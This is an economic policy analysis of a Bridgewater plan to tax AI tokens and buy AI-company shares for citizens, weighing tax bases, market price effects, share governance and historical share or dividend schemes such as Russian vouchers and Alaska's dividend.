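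Virginia also exempts data centre equipment from sales tax, which saved the industry an estimated $1.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*. Legislators considered ending the exemption but compromised on the electricity tax, which can recover less than a third of that sum and expires in July 2028. Technology companies had long protected their tax breaks by threatening to leave. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* explains that this threat weakened once other states began considering their own restrictions.

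Several members of Congress want something similar nationwide. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'* reports that Senator Warren has called for a "reasonable" excise tax on data centres' energy, under which bigger centres would pay more. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has introduced a bill with a rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the amount Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated American data centres used in 2023. The tax would probably raise more now, because data centres have grown since then.

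Even so, electricity could not replace tokens as the tax base for a plan of Bridgewater's size. If data centres used three times as much power as in 2023, raising $600 billion a year would require a tax of about $1.14 per kilowatt-hour, more than ten times what American industrial customers typically pay for electricity. A tax that high would drive data centres abroad, and Americans could still use the models running there untaxed. It would also apply equally to power used for AI, video streaming and photo storage.

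Senator Ron Wyden has proposed taxing data centre operators' revenue instead. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper on the plan suggests a low single-digit percentage rate. The tax would raise more as AI services became more valuable, but it would bring back the problem of how to price the work a company's data centres do for the company itself.

Wamhoff and colleagues list energy and token taxes alongside a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. The tax on replacing workers would be simplest to apply to a business such as a call centre that swapped its staff for chatbots, because the fall in payroll is easy to see. They regard stronger taxes on investment income and corporate profits as the minimum Congress should do, and also describe a tax that AI companies would pay in their own shares. Apart from the token tax, none of these would require counting tokens.

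Electricity records could help the IRS collect a token tax. If a company's data centres used twice as much power as the year before but its reported AI sales had not changed, auditors could examine that company first.

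## What market evidence says about buying the shares

Bridgewater's plan would require the government to spend the tax revenue on shares in AI companies. This would make it one of the largest buyers the stock market has seen, and purchases on that scale change the price the buyer pays.

### Which companies the government would buy

Hedgeweek and HedgeCo.Net report only that the money would go into "leading AI companies", without a list, portfolio weights or a method of purchase.

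The choice of shares is wide because several kinds of company share the income from AI. Nvidia designs chips, cloud companies such as Microsoft run data centres, and developers such as Anthropic train models. Nvidia mostly sells hardware rather than tokens, so citizens could own shares in a company that paid little of the tax. Some of the most important suppliers are foreign. TSMC of Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs.

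Unlisted companies have no daily market price, so the government would have to negotiate a price. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 shows how far apart reasonable prices can be. The company sold shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Those prices valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, $2 trillion and $1.75 trillion respectively. A government that had bought at the opening price would have lost 13% by the close.

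### How much $600 billion would buy

The table compares $600 billion with the value of five companies that would probably be on any list. Nvidia's value on 2 December 2026 comes from 卢 (2026), *英伟达市值一夜蒸发7900亿元*. Microsoft's value and that of Alphabet, Google's parent, come from Николаев (2026), *Nvidia покинула топ-3 самых крупных компаний*, published on 21 November. Anthropic's value is based on Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), which put the shares about 45% above the offer price on 4 December. OpenAI is unlisted, so the table uses the $852 billion at which investors valued it in March.

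| Company | Market value | Share of the company that $600 billion would buy | Spending if the government bought all five in proportion to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3.66 trillion | 16% | $162 billion |
| Microsoft | $3.60 trillion | 17% | $160 billion |
| Alphabet | $3.25 trillion | 18% | $144 billion |
| Anthropic | $2.17 trillion | 28% | $96 billion |
| OpenAI | $0.85 trillion | 70% | $38 billion |
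| All five | $13.5 trillion | 4.4% | $600 billion |

Bridgewater's top estimate would therefore buy 4.4% of the five companies. Only $134 billion of it would go to Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the rest would buy stakes in chip, advertising, office software and cloud computing businesses. If the government bought shares in only the two developers, it could own about a fifth of them.

$600 billion divided equally among about 343 million US residents is about $1,750 each. That would be about $440 of shares a year if the $600 billion is a total over four years, or $1,750 a year if it is an annual sum. The amount could easily be smaller. With a price elasticity of 1 and the usual budget offset, the budget would gain $333 billion, enough to buy 2.5% of the five companies, or about $970 of shares per person. Spending all of it on shares would leave nothing for the tax cuts and the help for displaced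 workers.

For comparison, Senator Bernie Sanders would take half of the largest AI companies through a tax paid in shares, and LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites an estimate that this half is worth $7 trillion.

The government could also run short of shares to buy. Anthropic raised $81 billion at $83 a share, so it sold about 980 million shares, or 5.4% of the company. Those shares were worth about $118 billion at the early December price, so a purchase of $96 billion would take four-fifths of them. More shares will reach the market as employees and early investors become free to sell, but some of the founders' shares may never reach it.

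### What large purchases do to prices

A large buyer pushes up the price because it has to persuade shareholders to sell. Some will sell for slightly more than today's price, but others, such as index funds, hold their shares almost regardless of price. If few owners will sell, the price has to rise a long way.

Announcing the purchases makes share prices rise before the government starts buying. If Congress passed a law in June that committed the government to start buying in January, traders would buy in June and hold the shares until then. Citizens would then receive fewer shares for the same money. The government could keep its daily orders secret, but the law setting the tax rate and naming what the revenue will buy would be public.

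Economists have most often studied the effect in stock indices. When a company joins the S&P 500, index funds have to buy its shares, although its prospects have hardly changed. Andrei Shleifer found in 1986 that new members' shares rose by almost 3% when S&P announced the change, and that most of the rise lasted for weeks. Lawrence Harris and Eitan Gurel also found a rise of about 3% in a study published that year, but in their data it almost disappeared within two weeks. Chang, Hong and Liskovich later compared companies just above and just below the size cutoff between two Russell indices. Companies just below the cutoff moved to the top of the smaller companies' index, where index funds bought more of their shares, and their share prices rose about 5%.

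Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that the average price rise when a company joins the S&P 500 fell from more than 7% in the 1990s to less than 1% in the 2010s. Traders have learned to predict which companies will join and to have shares ready to sell. Many new members also come from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, so funds tracking that index sell the shares just as S&P 500 funds buy them. The government could count on traders to prepare for its purchases, but not on other funds selling at the same time.

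Index studies are also limited because they measure the effect of buying one company's shares at a time. Sellers can replace those shares with a similar company's, so a small premium is enough to attract them. Investors would have fewer substitutes for shares in five of the world's most valuable companies, so the premium might need to be larger.

Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated how much buying shares raises prices across the whole American stock market, using purchases by different groups of investors between 1993 and 2018. To separate cause from effect, they isolated purchases that were unusual for a group and that general economic news did not explain. They found that each dollar moved from bonds into shares raised the value of the market by about $5. They attribute this to the many institutions that have to keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares and so cannot sell much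 when prices rise.

That estimate is at the high end. Samuel Hartzmark and David Solomon studied days when companies pay large dividends, which investors often use to buy more shares. Investors know the payment dates weeks ahead, yet the market still rises more on those days than on others. They estimate that each dollar of buying raises the market's total value by $1.50 to $2.30. Their study is more relevant to Bridgewater's plan because the plan's purchases would also be predictable.

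Governments and central banks have bought shares on this scale too. From 2010 to 2024, the Bank of Japan spent about 37 trillion yen (roughly $250 billion) on exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and ended up with about 7% of the Tokyo market. Many of the funds tracked the Nikkei 225, which gives more weight to companies with a high price per share, so the bank bought far more of some companies than their size justified. Andrea Barbon and Virginia Gianinazzi used these differences to compare companies and found a lasting price rise of about 1% for every 1% of a company's shares that the bank bought.

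In August 1998 the Hong Kong government spent HK$118 billion (about US$15 billion) in two weeks buying shares in the 33 companies in the Hang Seng index, to defeat speculators who were betting on a crash. The index rose 18%. Karan Bhanot and Palani-Rajan Kadapakkam estimated that these companies' shares gained about 24% relative to others, and that the gain lasted at least eight weeks. But Hong Kong acted by surprise during a panic, and investors probably reacted to the government's resolve as much as to its purchases. The Japanese programme, which was slow and public, is a better comparison for Bridgewater's proposal.

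The next table applies three of these estimates to a purchase of 4.4% of the five companies. The multiplier is the percentage by which the price rises when someone buys 1% of the shares. The last column shows what citizens' shares would be worth if the government paid the higher price for all of them and the rise later disappeared.

| Multiplier | Price rise | Increase in the companies' market value | Value of citizens' shares if the rise disappears |
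|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Japanese programme) | 4.4% | $0.6 trillion | $575 billion |
| 2 (dividend days) | 8.9% | $1.2 trillion | $551 billion |
| 5 (Gabaix and Koijen) | 22% | $3.0 trillion | $491 billion |

The first two rows are more plausible because Gabaix and Koijen's figure is for the whole market, and investors can find substitutes for five companies' shares more easily than for all shares. Even in the middle row, citizens would lose only about $140 of their $1,750 if the price effect faded. The price rise matters more for people who already own the companies.

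### Whether the plan would support the industry

Judged only by their effect on share prices, the purchases look like public support for the industry, as critics say. In the table's middle row, the government spends $600 billion and existing shareholders see the companies' value rise by $1.2 trillion.

The figures on share ownership imply that the gain would go to people who are already rich. After Anthropic's first week on the market, the venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each held a stake worth about $25 billion (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). An 8.9% rise would add $2.2 billion to each stake.

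But the tax would reduce the companies' profits, and it would continue after the government had finished buying. Suppose the tax raises $150 billion a year and investors value each dollar of lasting annual profit at $25. If AI companies absorb $30 billion of the tax each year and pass the rest on, their profits fall by about $24 billion after corporate tax, which lowers their market value by $600 billion. That cancels the gain in the table's first row. The gain in the second row would be cancelled if they absorbed about $61 billion a year, or two-fifths of the tax, and the gain with a multiplier of 5 would be cancelled only if they absorbed all of it.

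AI companies as a group would therefore probably lose from the plan, especially while a shortage of compute keeps them from raising prices further. Individual companies could still gain. Nvidia would attract $162 billion of share purchases and pay little of the tax itself, although it would sell fewer chips if the tax reduced AI use. A small developer that the government left off its list would pay the same 35% tax without any purchases of its shares. The criticism is most convincing as an objection to supporting the largest companies at the expense of their rivals.

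The government could also buy new shares directly from the companies. This would be a subsidy only if the government paid more than private investors would, because at the market price a company gives up a dollar of ownership for each dollar it receives. Jensen expects laboratories to face a capital crunch, and a law that forced the government to keep buying would protect them from it.

Japan's experience suggests that higher share prices do not always lead to more investment. Charoenwong, Morck and Wiwattanakantang found that when the Bank of Japan bought a company's shares, the company issued more shares but kept most of the proceeds as cash and short-term investments. AI developers would be more likely to spend the money, since they are short of chips and data centres.

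Share ownership could also make the government more lenient toward AI companies. If every voter owned AI shares, a rule that lowered their price would cost every voter money. The share plan could therefore make Bridgewater's proposals on compute harder to pass.

### What the new owners could control

The right to sell their shares would matter more to most citizens than the dividends, because large technology companies pay small dividends and young ones usually pay none. At a yield of 1%, shares worth $1,750 would pay $17.50 a year.

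The votes would be worth little at several of the companies. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's shares, elects most of Anthropic's board. The seven co-founders hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. That control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Even if the government spent all $600 billion on Anthropic and gave citizens 28% of the company, citizens still could not outvote the founders.

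Alphabet's founders hold about half of its votes through shares that the public cannot buy, and one class of its public shares has no vote. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Nvidia and Microsoft give each share one vote, and a 4.4% stake would make its holder one of their larger shareholders.

That influence would exist only if someone cast the votes together. If the stake were spread across 343 million people, most of whom would never vote, it would hardly affect a company's decisions. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* describes a proposal for a public wealth fund with a board. Its proponents reject direct distribution because giving the shares away would forfeit the influence they see as a benefit of public ownership. They also note that taking shares in proportion to a company's existing share classes would affect control at some companies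 more than at others.

Jensen argues for direct ownership because it would give politicians less control over the benefits. A public fund would give the public more say over AI companies, but it would also give politicians more say over the money. Bridgewater could reduce this conflict by giving citizens the shares and having an independent trustee vote them, but the press reports mention no such arrangement.

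### Shares as insurance against lost wages

The best financial argument for the plan is that AI shares could insure workers against losing income to AI. If companies replace employees with models, wages fall and the companies that sell the models earn more. A worker who owned shares in the companies selling the models would recover part of the lost pay. Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* (2026) makes a similar argument for universal basic capital, a policy of giving everyone an ownership stake in productive assets, on the grounds that AI increasingly separates wealth creation from jobs and income.

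The amounts are small, however. A worker who earns $60,000 and takes a 10% pay cut loses $6,000 a year. Selling 4% of a $1,750 holding each year would bring in $70. The worker would need $150,000 of shares to replace the lost pay at that rate, so the share price would have to rise 86-fold. If the tax raised $600 billion every year for a decade, each person would receive $17,500 of shares before any change in price, and the price would have to rise about ninefold. The insurance argument therefore depends on reading Bridgewater's estimate as an annual figure, or on the government continuing to buy for decades.

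The insurance would also have to pay out when people needed it, but share prices and employment usually fall together. American shares lost 57% of their value between October 2007 and March 2009, while unemployment was climbing from about 5% towards 10%. If companies wait for a downturn to replace staff, as Jensen says they often have, workers could lose their jobs when their AI shares were worth least, even if the shares rose strongly over the following decade.

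Finally, the companies in the portfolio would have to be the ones that profit. *The Commanding Heights* (Manidis and Roberts, 2026) argues that new frontier models become commodities within months. It predicts that lasting wealth will go to whoever controls the things that AI must pass through to be useful, noting that Gutenberg went insolvent and that the great railway fortunes went to men who never built a locomotive. Bridgewater has similarly written that many earlier winners, such as Alphabet and Meta, "were small or did not yet exist". Google was 18 months old when the dot-com boom peaked in March 2000, and Facebook started in 2004.

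Competition from cheap models could cause workers to lose wages without AI developers earning more profit. Amazon's shares rose 1.45% on 1 December 2026 after it unveiled an open-weight model called Ergo, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). A cloud company can afford to give a model away because customers still pay for the computers that run it. If models became nearly free, employers could replace staff at very little cost, and the savings would go to those employers or their customers. Shares in Anthropic and OpenAI would then be poor insurance for a dismissed worker. Shares in the whole stock market would be better because they would include many of the companies that had cut their wage bills.

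### The risk of buying at a peak

Bridgewater's executives began warning about an AI bubble before they proposed buying AI shares for the public. According to Bridgewater's list of its AI research, Jensen predicted a bubble in September 2024, arguing that the greatest bubbles require a transformational technology and favourable economic and monetary conditions, and that both were present.

By late 2025 Jensen was more worried. In *The AI Boom Has Reached a More Dangerous Phase*, he saw "a reasonable probability that we will soon find ourselves in a bubble". A year earlier, his firm had thought most AI companies were cheap compared with the likely outcomes, but their share prices now reflected expectations of significant growth. Technology companies had paid for the early data centres mostly out of their own cash, but the next ones would need huge sums from outside investors. He also said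 the boom could fail if a breakthrough in how companies supply compute made many new data centres obsolete, if progress in language models stalled, or if voters turned against AI. He did not expect any of these, and he still saw a favourable outlook for much of the industry.

Ray Dalio, Bridgewater's founder, who gave up control of the firm in 2022, goes further, calling AI both one of the biggest forces for productivity and a bubble that will have "devastating effects on many people" (Pringle, 2026, *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*). A strategist quoted by Dina described Anthropic's listing as coming "late in the A.I. cycle".

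None of them can predict when prices will peak. Anyone who had avoided AI shares since Jensen's 2024 warning would have missed large gains. But many investors in the dot-com boom paid too much for their shares, even though the internet changed the economy about as much as they had hoped. The Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, which would have turned $1,750 into $385, and it took 15 years to recover. Cisco, which made the equipment that ran the internet and was briefly the world's most valuable company, did not regain its peak until December 2025.

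Single companies carry further risks unrelated to AI's progress. Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was resigning over a scandal. By 21 November its shares had fallen more than 29% since late October, according to Николаев. Nvidia's value then rose by about a quarter, but on 2 December it fell by $119 billion. Interest rates are another risk, because higher rates reduce what investors will pay for profits far in the future. In early December traders saw almost a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that month, Xinhua reported.

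Buying over several years reduces the risk of buying everything at a bad time, but the token tax would partly undo that protection. It would raise the most money when customers were spending heavily on AI, and AI shares would tend to be expensive at those times. Suppose the share price fell from $100 one year to $50 the next, and tax revenue fell from $200 billion to $100 billion. The government would buy 2 billion shares each year, or 4 billion in total. If it saved $50 billion from the first year and spent $150 billion each year, it would get 4.5 billion shares for the same $300 billion.

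## What happened when governments gave citizens shares or dividends

Bridgewater's plan assumes that ownership will still be widely spread years after the government hands out the shares. It also assumes that politicians will have less say over shares people own than over government payments, an argument Hedgeweek attributes to Jensen. Past schemes suggest that ownership stays widely spread only if people cannot sell quickly, and that owning shares protects what people already have but not what a government has promised to give them later.

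### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

When communism ended, governments owned nearly every large company and few citizens had the savings to buy one. Russia and Czechoslovakia gave people vouchers to exchange for shares.

From October 1992 every Russian, including children, could pay 25 roubles for a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. About 144 million of the country's 148 million people did so. They could use it to bid for a company's shares, hand it to an investment fund or sell it. Vouchers sold for about $20 near the end of the programme in 1994. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who had worked on the programme, calculated that this price implied a total value of less than $12 billion for all of Russian industry.

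Most shares never reached the public auctions. Workers and managers could choose to buy 51% of their own company's voting shares at a low price based on old book values, and about three-quarters of companies took this option. Insiders ended up with about two-thirds of the typical company. Managers then bought shares cheaply from their workers, and some threatened to dismiss anyone who sold to an outsider.

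In late 1995 the Russian government, short of money before an election, gave banks stakes in a dozen large companies as security for loans that it never repaid. The banks ran the auctions of these stakes and won most of them. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's group got 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million, and within two years Yukos was worth several billion dollars on the stock market. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky found that by 2003, 22 business groups accounted for about two-fifths of sales in the industries they studied. Some of the best-known oil and metals fortunes came from the 1995 deals, so the vouchers only partly explain this concentration.

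In Czechoslovakia, adults paid 1,035 crowns, about a week's wages, for a book of 1,000 points, which they used to bid for shares over several rounds. Between rounds, officials raised the price of shares that had too many bids and cut the price of those that had too few. Few people signed up until private investment funds began to advertise. One group, Harvard Capital and Consulting (which had no connection to the university), promised people ten times the cost of the book after a year and a day. About 8.5 million people, three-quarters of those eligible, took part in the first wave in 1992. On average they received shares with a book value of about $1,200, although market prices were often much lower.

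Savers gave the funds 72% of their points in that wave, so a few dozen fund managers came to control much of the country's industry. A manager who controlled a factory could sell its machines or goods cheaply to a company the manager owned, leaving the other shareholders with a business stripped of its assets. Czechs called this "tunnelling", and economists adopted the word. A Czech court later convicted Harvard's founder, Viktor Kožený, of fraud in his absence. The number of companies listed in Prague fell from more than 1,600 in 1996 to about 300 in 1998.

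Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova, who had advised on Russian company law, blame the government for privatising before courts and regulators could stop managers from stealing. Shleifer and Daniel Treisman answer that the same managers were already stripping state property and would have kept doing so. The Czech experience supports the legal explanation. Edward Glaeser, Simon Johnson and Shleifer compared the Czech Republic with Poland, where a strict securities regulator protected small shareholders and the stock market grew while Prague's shrank. Poland also listed fewer and better companies to begin with, which probably explains some of the difference.

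### Which of these problems Americans would face

American law would prevent most such theft. A citizen with Nvidia shares could check the price every day, read audited accounts and join a lawsuit if managers diverted the company's assets. No manager could buy half of Nvidia at an outdated book value. But while OpenAI remained unlisted, citizens could not easily tell whether an offer for their shares in it was fair.

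The pressure to sell would be similar, though. *Universal Basic Capital*, by Berggruen and Gardels, cites a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings. For them, $1,750 of shares would be most of their financial wealth, and they would have good reason to sell the shares to pay for a car repair.

Suppose everyone received the same number of shares, the richest tenth kept all of theirs and everyone else sold half. If the shares sold were divided among buyers the way stock ownership is divided today, 87% of them would go to the richest tenth. That group would then hold about 49% of the shares the government had given away, up from 10% on the first day. But the sellers would have received the market price, whereas many Russians sold a claim on an oil company for $20.

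Citizens might also hand their shares to funds, as the Czechs did. American funds are far better regulated, but small accounts are expensive to run. A fee of $3 a month would take about 2% a year from a $1,750 holding.

Even with good company law, citizens can lose money if the company does badly. In 1979 the Canadian province of British Columbia gave residents five free shares each in a company that owned former government interests in forestry and energy. More than two million people accepted. The shares sold for C$6 at first and rose above C$9, but the company bought an expensive coal business, and within a few years the shares had lost most of their value.

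### Alaska's dividend and the 2016 veto

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, and the state spent the money within a few years. Voters responded in 1976 by amending the constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other mineral income into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but not spend it. The fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025.

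The legislature first planned to pay larger dividends to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck that down in 1982. Since then the state has paid every eligible resident the same amount, children included. A 1982 law sets the dividend as follows:

dividend = 0.21 × (fund's net income over five years) × ½ ÷ number of eligible residents

If the fund earned $20 billion over five years and 630,000 people qualified, each would receive about $3,330. Averaging earnings over five years keeps one bad year from eliminating the payment. The dividend was $331 at its lowest, in 1984, and $2,072 in 2015.

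Oil prices then collapsed, leaving the state with a deficit of more than $3 billion. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, so each Alaskan received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the formula did not oblige the state to pay. The legislature has to approve the money every year, and the governor can veto it.

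A 2018 law lets the state withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, for public services and dividends together. The law left the 1982 dividend formula in place, but legislators no longer follow it, and dividends now compete with schools and police for money in every budget. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising full dividends and back payments, but he could not get the legislature to pay them. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000. Under the formula, it would have been more than $3,500.

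This is the best evidence for Jensen's view, since a governor acting alone halved every resident's payment. If Alaskans had owned the fund's shares themselves, Walker could not have cut their dividends. But the state would still have had a deficit, and Walker had also asked for an income tax, which the legislature refused to pass. Direct ownership would have forced politicians to raise taxes or cut services openly, and a tax could have taken back much of what the shares paid.

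The dividend also lasted 34 years before anyone cut it. Politicians had little to gain by attacking it, because it goes to nearly every voter and economists have found that it has not reduced overall employment. Shareholders depend on other people's decisions too, since a company's directors choose whether to pay a dividend.

### Norway's collective fund

Norway also saves its oil money, but its citizens own it only collectively. The Finance Ministry holds the Government Pension Fund Global on the public's behalf, and an arm of the central bank invests it. Berggruen and Gardels value the fund at $1.8 trillion, or about $320,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. No Norwegian can sell, withdraw or bequeath a share of it, and the fund pays no individual dividend. The government may spend roughly the fund's expected real return, which it estimates at 3% a year. Three percent of $1.8 trillion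 is about $54 billion, or $9,600 per person, and the money pays for things such as hospitals and pensions.

Parliament could change the 3% guideline by a simple vote, and governments exceeded it during the financial crisis and the pandemic. They later returned to it, and the fund kept growing. Norway's experience is therefore evidence against the idea that only private ownership can keep politicians from spending the capital. However, Norway's politicians, unlike Congress, had the advantage of governing a rich state with little debt.

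Collective ownership also lets a single owner vote all the shares. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and publishes how it will vote before shareholders' meetings. It invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government does not regulate most of the companies in which it holds shares. Bridgewater's plan, by contrast, would give Americans shares in companies that their own government is supposed to supervise.

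Politics has still affected Norway's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025, parliament suspended the exclusion of more companies on ethical grounds after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. Owning shares in AI companies could likewise make the US government lenient toward them.

### Accounts for children in Britain and the United States

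Britain gave individual children shares, or cash savings if their parents preferred. The government put at least £250 into a Child Trust Fund for each child born between September 2002 and early January 2011, and more for those from poorer families. If parents did not open the account, the government did. Nobody could withdraw the money until the child turned 18.

In 2010 a new government reduced the payments to cut spending, then ended them for newborns. Children who already had an account kept it, but their younger brothers and sisters got nothing. Money already in the accounts was therefore safer than Alaska's dividend, but future payments were just as vulnerable to cuts. The same would be true of Bridgewater's plan. If the government bought shares every year, Congress could stop after the first year, and citizens would never receive most of what they expected.

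Many young adults have never collected their money. Paudel (2026), in *60 million children got Trump Accounts*, cites British tax authority figures from September 2026. Around 827,000 of the about 3.8 million accounts that had matured since 2020 were still unclaimed, with an average of £2,310 in each and £1.9 billion in total. They were unclaimed because families had moved, lost letters or never known that the government had opened an account.

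The United States began a similar scheme, "Trump accounts", on 4 July 2026. These are tax-advantaged investment accounts for children under 18, and most of the money goes into low-cost funds that track the American stock market. The government contributes $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 through 2028. According to the U.S. government's *The American Dream Starts Now*, the child owns the account, a parent is its custodian until the child turns 18, and families can add up to $5,000 a year.

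At first parents had to sign up, and the Treasury processed only about 5.6 million forms, although roughly 73.4 million children were eligible (Tronco, 2026, *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*). The Treasury then created accounts for the rest automatically. But a parent still has to claim the account through an app, prove their identity, and separately opt in to receive the $1,000. By early December about 1.7 million children had received the money, roughly a quarter of those eligible for it, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate quoted in Political Wire's *Millions Aren't Claiming Their Kids' Trump Accounts* (2026).

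Private donors have reached far more children by not requiring parents to claim the money first. Michael and Susan Dell say they have put $250 into the accounts of almost 25 million children. EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that more than 27 million accounts held money on 1 December, with a total of over $9 billion, or about $330 each on average. The Dells' deposits are the main reason so many accounts held money. EconoTimes also mentions a college savings grant in Maine that enrolled only about 40% of children when parents had to opt in.

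Since 2017, Israel has paid a monthly sum into a savings plan for every child who receives child allowance, even if the parents don't choose a fund. Parents of about a third of the children born in 2023 never chose one, so the money went into a default fund.

The American accounts have also become a trial of giving people shares in a single company. Lake (2026) explains in *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts* that new Treasury rules let a company's owners donate its shares through a charity. Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, pledged 2 million shares, worth about $150 each. SpaceX makes rockets and owns the AI developer xAI. Revell (2026) reports in *Trump Accounts explained* that by late November, SpaceX and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised two shares to every active account.

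Families cannot choose or reject donated shares and must keep them for five years, according to PBS News' *Trump Accounts expand to millions of children, but new rules raise questions* (2026). At the October price, two shares would be worth about $300. A child with only those shares and the Dells' $250 would have more than half of the account in one company. *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026) describes advisers having to explain that risk to parents who can do nothing about it. Under Bridgewater's proposal, citizens would own shares in several companies, but those shares would probably fall together if AI stocks crashed.

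### Who controls the shares

The table also includes a 1971 case in which Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims partly by giving about 80,000 people shares in new regional corporations.

| Case | Who holds title | Whether the holder may sell | Who votes the shares | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian vouchers | Citizens, insiders or funds | Yes, at once | Owners, often under managers' pressure | Government |
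| Czechoslovak vouchers | Citizens or funds | Yes, once they had the shares | Mostly fund managers | Parliament |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | The state | No | The fund's managers | Legislature and governor for the dividend; voters for the principal |
| Alaska Native corporations | Individuals | No, unless shareholders lift the ban | Individuals | Congress and shareholders |
| Norway's fund | The state | No | Central bank's investment arm | Parliament |
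| Child Trust Funds | The child | From age 18 | Usually fund managers | Parliament |
| Trump accounts | The child | From age 18; donated shares only after five years | Usually fund managers | Congress and the Treasury |
| Bridgewater's plan | Citizens | Not specified | Not specified | Congress |

Citizens' ownership of shares depends on the laws that protect it. In late 2010 the Hungarian government told about 3 million people with private pension accounts to move their savings to the state or stop earning a state pension. About 97% of them complied, and the government gained assets worth roughly $14 billion. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, so Congress could not seize citizens' shares without paying for them. It could still tax the shares heavily or change when people may sell them.

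### Choices Bridgewater would have to make

A ban on early sales is the simplest way to keep ownership spread out, but it conflicts with the idea of shares as insurance. A worker who lost a job to AI in the second year of a five-year ban would have shares but couldn't sell them. Congress could allow early sales after a layoff, but would then have to decide who counts as laid off. Congress would also have to stop people from borrowing against the shares, or lenders would advance cash and take the shares later. If the ban ended for everyone at once, hundreds of billions of dollars of shares could reach the market together. Letting people sell a fifth of their holding each year would spread out the sales.

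The 1971 law that set up the Alaska Native corporations barred shareholders from selling their shares for 20 years. Congress extended the ban indefinitely in 1987 because it worried that outsiders would buy up the corporations and their land, though a corporation's shareholders could vote to lift it. Ownership has stayed mostly within Native families. But Congress was able to extend the ban, so a ban that keeps shares out of rich investors' hands also gives politicians some of the control that Jensen wants to remove.

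Bridgewater would also have to decide who would receive shares. The next table divides $600 billion of shares equally, assuming about 343 million residents, of whom 73 million are children and 25 million are not citizens.

| Who receives shares | Value per person |
|---|---|
| All residents | $1,750 |
| Citizens of all ages | $1,890 |
| Adult residents only | $2,220 |

A couple with two children would receive $7,000 if all residents counted, but $4,440 if children did not. If children were included, someone would have to hold their shares for them, and a parent with an unpaid bill might sell them. Trump accounts can already hold shares for children until they turn 18. Congress could use these accounts instead of building a new system, provided it dropped the requirement to claim one.

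A single handout would also leave out everyone born afterwards. Alaska Natives born after the 1971 law took effect could get shares only through inheritance or gifts until some corporations voted to issue new ones. Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year, so giving each baby $1,750 of shares would cost about $6.3 billion a year, roughly 1% of Bridgewater's top estimate.

The press accounts refer to "citizens", which would exclude noncitizens who pay American taxes and would bear part of the token tax through higher prices. Alaska pays its dividend to permanent residents and refugees as well as citizens, but only if they have lived in the state for a full calendar year. Congress could adopt a similar rule, although a waiting period would also exclude some Americans returning from abroad.

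Shares could also make some people ineligible for other benefits. Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for poor people who are elderly or disabled, generally goes only to individuals with less than $2,000 in countable assets. A recipient with $300 in the bank who received $1,750 of AI shares could lose the payment unless Congress exempted the shares.

If people can leave their shares to their heirs, holdings will slowly become unequal even without sales, because an only child inherits more than each of five siblings does. The government could instead take the shares back at death and give them to newborns. About 3 million Americans die each year, so their shares would cover most of the cost of the newborns' shares. But owners could avoid this by selling before they died, so the rule would work only with a permanent ban on sales. Citizens would then have the dividends and perhaps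 a vote for life, which is closer to what Alaskans have than to the direct ownership Bridgewater describes.

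## Shares or a basic income: what trials show

Bridgewater could have proposed paying out the tax in cash. According to Hedgeweek, Jensen argues that shares would give people a fuller part in the economy than government payments would, and that politicians would have less control over how and when people benefit. Alaska's halved dividend gives some support to the second claim. Researchers can test the first by giving some people assets or cash and comparing them with people who get neither.

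The case for cash is that it arrives at once, people can spend it on whatever they need most, and a stock market crash does not shrink it. If an American on typical full-time pay lost their job during a crash, a $1,750 cash grant would cover about a week and a half of lost pay, while the same amount put into AI shares before the crash might cover only a few days.

The government can also direct cash to the people who need it. 杨 describes an American programme that began in March 2026 for people who had lost jobs to AI in fields such as technology and marketing. It pays them about $1,000 a month for a year and offers training and help with finding work. With $600 billion, the government could pay the same amount to 50 million people, nearly a third of the workforce.

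### What $600 billion would give each person

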